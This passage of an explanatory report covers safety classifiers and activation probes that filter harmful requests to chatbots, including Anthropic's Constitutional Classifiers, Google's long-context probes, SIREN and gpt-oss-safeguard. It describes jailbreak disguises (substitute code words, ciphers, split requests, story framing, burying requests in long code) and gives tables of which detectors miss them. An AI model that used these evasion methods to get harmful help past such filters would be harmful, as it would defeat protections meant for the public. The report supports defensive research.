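3. Further steps translate and paraphrase the texts or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. Some texts go through several of these changes in a row.
4. The developers train one classifier for requests and another for replies on the results, together with a pool of ordinary harmless texts.

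The labels follow from the rules, so nobody has to label the variants by hand. For example, a health service could write one rule about lowering a person's temperature and another about weather, cooking and pop songs. It would then get labeled fever questions and harmless lookalikes in German, in slang and with spelling mistakes.

The permitted topics mattered as much as the variety. Including examples generated from them improved detection of attacks by more than 40 per cent, because the classifiers could draw the boundary between permitted and harmful content more precisely and the researchers could set thresholds less cautiously. Karne's experiment with indirect requests also suggests that permitted examples matter, since a guard trained only on harmful examples of a style began to flag the style itself.

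Sharma and colleagues also trained the request classifier to block any attempt to set up a code or disguise the reply, whatever the topic. This partly solves the problem of private codes, because a user who wants help in such a code has to explain it or supply enough context for the chatbot to infer it. The classifier can block the conversation when it detects an explanation, without decoding anything. The rule also blocks people who use ciphers for fun, and it can fail if the user introduces the code indirectly, for instance through a riddle.

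### The results of 2025

The first version was robust, but it refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable. Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. Nobody found one in an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts. One of the two most successful tactics was to paraphrase the question so that it sounded innocent, although Sharma and colleagues think this mainly exploited their automatic scoring, which gave credit for general technical detail.

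An improved version of the classifiers, limited to chemical weapons, had a far lower false positive rate. The researchers tested it on jailbreak attempts that used disguises absent from the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14 per cent of these attempts without the classifiers and 95 per cent with them. The classifiers raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model.

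The 95 per cent figure is good evidence that variety in training helps with unfamiliar disguises. It is probably somewhat too high, because the same team devised both the familiar and the unfamiliar disguises and chose the thresholds partly by their results on its own jailbreak dataset. The low refusal rate also depends on who is asking. The classifiers flagged 1.5 per cent of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test, but 26 per cent of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

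The reply classifier did better on unfamiliar disguises than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest two reasons. A request in a strange form can still produce a reply in an ordinary form, so the reply classifier may see a familiar form even when the request classifier does not. Strange disguises also tend to make the model answer badly, and bad answers look suspicious. A detector that checks replies may therefore catch a disguised request that the request classifier missed because its surface form was not in the training data.

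### Judging the reply together with the request

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that got around this design. Some split a request into harmless-looking pieces and had the model reassemble them. Others had the model answer in substitute words. In the fever example, the user would say that "kettle" stands for a feverish child, and the reply would explain how to cool a kettle. A classifier that sees only the reply lacks the information needed to interpret it.

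Such disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. On the hardest part of GPQA, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent under one disguise and to 32 per cent under another. Because the loss varies so much, an attacker might find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

Anthropic addressed this with an "exchange classifier", which judges each part of the reply in the context of the request. This took more compute, so the researchers looked for arrangements that needed less. The table shows the four systems they compared. Its third column gives the number of high-risk weaknesses, which are attacks that got at least half the detail an unprotected model gives on more than five of the eight target questions.

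| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | High-risk weaknesses found | Attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

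The saving in cost is certain, but the gain in robustness is less so because the counts are so small. An exchange classifier no better than the old system would still have had two or fewer weaknesses about one time in four. The three newer systems together had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 queries, and a count that low would occur about one time in twenty if they were no better than the old system. The rewards, some of the questions and the protected models also changed between rounds. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, using automated tools and considerable effort.

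Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent from 2025. This makes the improvement look larger than it is, because their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073 per cent. The two intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one.

The final system ran in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025, without blocking anything. It would have refused 0.05 per cent of prompts, or 500 in a million, the same as for the imaginary chatbot in the previous section. Some of those 500 may have been harmful, so this figure is not a false positive rate, and it does not measure recall either.

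### How the probe in the final system works

The probe in the last row is still linear, but it differs in three ways from the probes that did badly in earlier sections. It uses the activations of every layer instead of one. It scores the conversation continuously, averaging over 16 tokens at a time during training so that one odd token cannot trigger it. Its training also concentrates on the most suspicious part of each conversation.

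This last change solves a problem with the labels, which apply to whole conversations. A harmful conversation may begin with a harmless greeting, and ordinary training would teach the probe that the greeting is suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give the error at position t the weight

weight at t = e^(z_t) / (sum of e^z over all positions)

where z is the averaged score. If three positions score −4, 0 and 3, their weights are 0.1, 4.7 and 95.2 per cent. The greeting, at −4, has almost no influence on training. In a harmless conversation, the same formula puts nearly all the weight on the position closest to a false alarm.

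The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 attack conversations from people whose attempts were not in the training data. About 1.4 per cent of the attacks succeeded at thresholds that flagged 0.1 per cent of a set of ordinary conversations. The probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a complete language model. Probes on fewer layers did worse. The main probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the language-model classifiers did, so it shares earlier probes' weakness of reacting to dangerous topics.

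Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two language-model classifiers. The language models' rankings agreed more closely with each other than with the probe's. So the two kinds of detector tend to miss different attacks, even though they were trained on the same data.

### Short training texts and very long inputs

Length can also make a surface form unfamiliar. Google's Gemini models accept inputs of about a million tokens, and someone can hide a harmful request among hundreds of thousands of lines of harmless code. Kramár and colleagues trained probes for cyber misuse on 3,175 mostly short prompts and tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

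The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 5 and each token of ordinary code scores −1. A 100-token harmful request on its own averages 5. If the same request is inside 900,000 tokens of code, the average is almost exactly −1, and the probe misses it.

The researchers tried several other ways to combine the scores:

- An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight. But even if each harmful token in the example has 1,000 times the weight of a code token, the code still has 90 per cent of the total weight, and the average is −0.4.
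- A MultiMax probe takes the highest score instead of an average, so extra code cannot dilute it. But more text means more chances of a freak high score. If one harmless token in a million exceeds the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59 per cent chance of setting off the detector.
- A rolling attention probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and then uses the highest. A single odd token has less influence, and text outside the window has none.
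- AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, tried about 2,500 designs. The best ones resembled MultiMax.

The table shows the share of attacks each detector missed, except in the last column, which shows the share of long harmless prompts it flagged. The "stories" are attacks that a language model embedded in a narrative.

| Detector | Short attacks | Long attacks | Attacks over several turns | Known jailbreaks | Stories | Long harmless prompts flagged |
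|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.2% | 44.8% | 7.8% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 9.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 11.3% | 27.6% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
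| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

A better design solved most of the problem with long prompts without any long training examples. Training on long prompts also solved it, but cost 22 times as much. Neither change helped much when attacks were worded differently. The rolling attention probe missed 9 per cent of plain attacks and 42 per cent of attacks told as stories. It also missed a quarter of attacks spread over several turns, but the training data contained only 41 examples of these. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model given written instructions, did better on both stories and multi-turn attacks, though it too missed stories twice as often as plain attacks.

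The rolling attention probe did better than Gemini on long attacks and known jailbreaks. It also wrongly flagged 7 per cent of short, harmless questions about computer security, compared with 14 per cent for Gemini. Kramár and colleagues warn that none of their methods does much to stop attackers who adapt to the detector.

### Using more of the model's internals

Like Anthropic's probe, the SIREN detector gains from reading every layer. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built it on open models in *LLM Safety From Within*. They first train a separate linear probe on each layer, with a penalty that pushes most of the probe's weights to zero. They then keep the activations with the largest remaining weights, give more influence to the layers whose probes did best, and train a small neural network on the combination.

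Single-layer probes reached an average F1 of at most about 79 per cent on seven public test sets, with the best results in the middle layers. Combining the layers, as SIREN does, raised this by about 8 points. On Qwen3 4B, SIREN averaged 86.7 per cent, compared with 83.4 for Qwen3Guard, a guard model built from the same base model. SIREN needed about a quarter of the computation because it processes the text once and does not generate a written verdict.

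These averages are a weak test of coverage because SIREN trained on the training portions of the same seven datasets, which gave it an advantage on their held-back examples. Jiao and colleagues suggest that SIREN balances precision and recall consistently across the datasets because the underlying models have a universal concept of harm, but training on all seven would produce the same consistency.

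Their test on unfamiliar data is more informative. It used the written reasoning of three models in response to harmful prompts, a kind of text missing from SIREN's training. SIREN beat 8-billion-parameter guard models by an average of 11.2 F1 points. So it worked on at least one unfamiliar type of text, although the paper includes no tests on slang, ciphers or deliberate rewording. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) extends detection from internal states to the sequences of steps that AI agents take.

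A probe can also combine activations in more complicated ways. Oldfield and colleagues start with an ordinary linear probe and add terms that depend on products of activations:

score = b + w · h + λ₁(u₁ · h)² + λ₂(u₂ · h)² + ...

Training sets the directions u and the numbers λ, and cubes and higher powers can be added after the squares. Suppose an activation x is 1 for harmful English texts and −1 for harmless ones, with the signs reversed for texts in a certain slang. A second activation y is 1 for English and −1 for slang. Harmful texts are then at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and harmless ones at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). No straight line separates the two groups, but the product xy is positive for every harmful text and negative for every harmless one. Squares can express this product, since xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4.

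The extra terms improved accuracy over linear probes by up to 10 per cent for some categories of harmful prompt. The probe can stop after the linear part when that part gives a clear result, so it uses only slightly more compute on average. But in the example above, training could discover the product only if the training texts included the slang. With English texts alone, the first activation would separate them perfectly, and the probe would get every slang text wrong.

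Probing a model's internals may be most useful for encoded text. Kramár and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes defended against cipher attacks better than language models did. This result fits the idea that a host model can sometimes decode a message that a separate guard model cannot.

### Giving the guard a definition

A written definition can resolve ambiguities that labelled examples leave. For example, the definition "The writer wants to lower a person's temperature" rules out a rule based on the word "fever" without a contrasting example. OpenAI's open guard model gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy from the operator along with each text, then reasons in writing about whether the text violates the policy. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), operators can use their own categories, definitions and thresholds. A change to the policy takes effect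 with the next text, without new training.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which a model had to apply several policies to each text and got credit only if every verdict was right. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b was correct for 46.3 per cent of texts, compared with 32.5 per cent for the general model from which OpenAI made it. Training in how to apply policies therefore raised accuracy by 13.8 percentage points. OpenAI's internal version, Safety Reasoner, reached 52.2 per cent.

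Definitions may cover rare forms better than examples do. The experiments in earlier sections suggest that definitions reduce the effect of wording. In Karne's test, indirect wording reduced recall less for gpt-oss-safeguard than for any of the three guards trained on labelled examples. In BabelSafe, gpt-oss-safeguard was the only guard that received the relevant rule, and it kept most of its recall when official-sounding language replaced plain wording. But it also reasons before it answers and is larger than the other guards, so the definition may not fully explain these results. The trained guards caught more of Karne's blunt requests, so examples worked better for common forms.

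Sharma and colleagues made a more direct comparison between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written description of what to block, and classifiers they trained from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. Whether or not the prompt included worked examples, the trained classifiers stopped more jailbreaks, refused less ordinary traffic and cost less to run. These language models were from 2024, and newer ones may apply a description better. But OpenAI reached a similar conclusion a year later, that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat its own gpt-oss-safeguard, especially for complex risks.

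A definition also doesn't supply the meaning of unfamiliar terms. If a guard hasn't learned that "the kettle is on" refers to a fever, a perfect definition of fever questions won't help it. The policy's wording affects some verdicts too, as it did for the safety judges described earlier.

The two approaches overlap in practice. Anthropic's method applies the definition once, when a language model writes the training examples, and the resulting classifier takes little compute to run. A policy-reading guard applies the definition to every text, which is flexible but slow. TechInformed, a trade publication, reports that OpenAI has used up to 16 per cent of total computing for safety reasoning in some product launches. OpenAI limits this by using smaller classifiers to select which texts the reasoning model checks.

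### What a second stage cannot recover

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all combine a detector that uses little compute with one that uses more. For example, a probe might pass suspicious prompts to a guard model, which decides whether to block them.

| | Harmful, familiar wording | Harmful, new slang | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 160 | 40 | 999,800 |
| Passed on by the probe | 152 | 4 | 49,990 |
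| Blocked by the guard model | 144 | 4 | 400 |

The probe alone has a recall of 78 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent, far too high for blocking. The guard model reduces the false positive rate to 0.04 per cent and recall to 74 per cent. In general, the rates multiply:

recall = probe's recall × guard's recall on the harmful prompts it receives

false positive rate = probe's rate × guard's rate on the harmless prompts it receives

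The guard's recall on the prompts it receives is 148 out of 156, or 95 per cent. However well it handles slang, 36 of the 40 slang prompts never reach it. Even a flawless guard could not raise total recall above the probe's 78 per cent.

The remedy is to lower the probe's threshold. If the probe passed on a fifth of harmless traffic, it might include 158 of the familiar prompts and 24 of those in slang, and recall could reach 91 per cent. The guard would then have four times as many prompts to check. Since the first stage does not block anything itself, its false alarms cost computing, not refused customers. The total cost per prompt is

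cost = cost of first stage + share passed on × cost of second stage

In Anthropic's system with two language models, the first stage used about a third as much compute per request as the second and passed on about 10 per cent of traffic. The first stage therefore accounted for 77 per cent of the total compute (0.33 out of 0.43). Replacing it with a probe, which uses almost no compute, removed most of that share. The probe passed on about 5.5 per cent of real traffic.

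Anthropic's probe also continues to score the conversation during the reply, so a slang request that it misses at first can still reach the better second-stage classifier if the answer is in plain language. A conversation that stays below the probe's threshold throughout never reaches that classifier.

Google's version uses two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower one, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. With about 8 per cent of prompts going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either detector alone. It can also outperform Gemini alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues caution that the error ranges overlap for most settings. The language model can't correct the probe's mistakes on prompts that score outside the two thresholds, so it helps with unfamiliar wording only when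 the score falls between them.

### Updating filters after release

Slang and jailbreaks change, so a filter needs new data after its release. Written rules make this data faster to produce, because a developer can add a topic or a newly discovered disguise and generate thousands of examples without collecting them by hand. Sharma and colleagues did this whenever they noticed a weakness during development. When one version refused a harmless topic too often, they added it to the permitted list for the next, which reduced false alarms. They recommend testing each new version on old attacks, since a classifier can improve on average but become vulnerable to a particular jailbreak.

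Updates help only with forms that somebody has found. A guard model that reads a written policy can be fixed sooner after a new form is found, perhaps within minutes, but somebody still has to notice the new slang and add it to the policy. Until then, coverage depends on what the detector can infer from context.

By the end of 2026, at least one leading developer considered its filters inadequate for its next models. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. According to *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (WORLD, 2026), it will last until the company has better internal systems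 for flagging harmful use.

The pause is compatible with the good results Anthropic published in January. Those results covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they were for the safeguards on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A stronger model can give more dangerous help with each request that gets through, so a miss rate that was acceptable for one model may be too high for the next.
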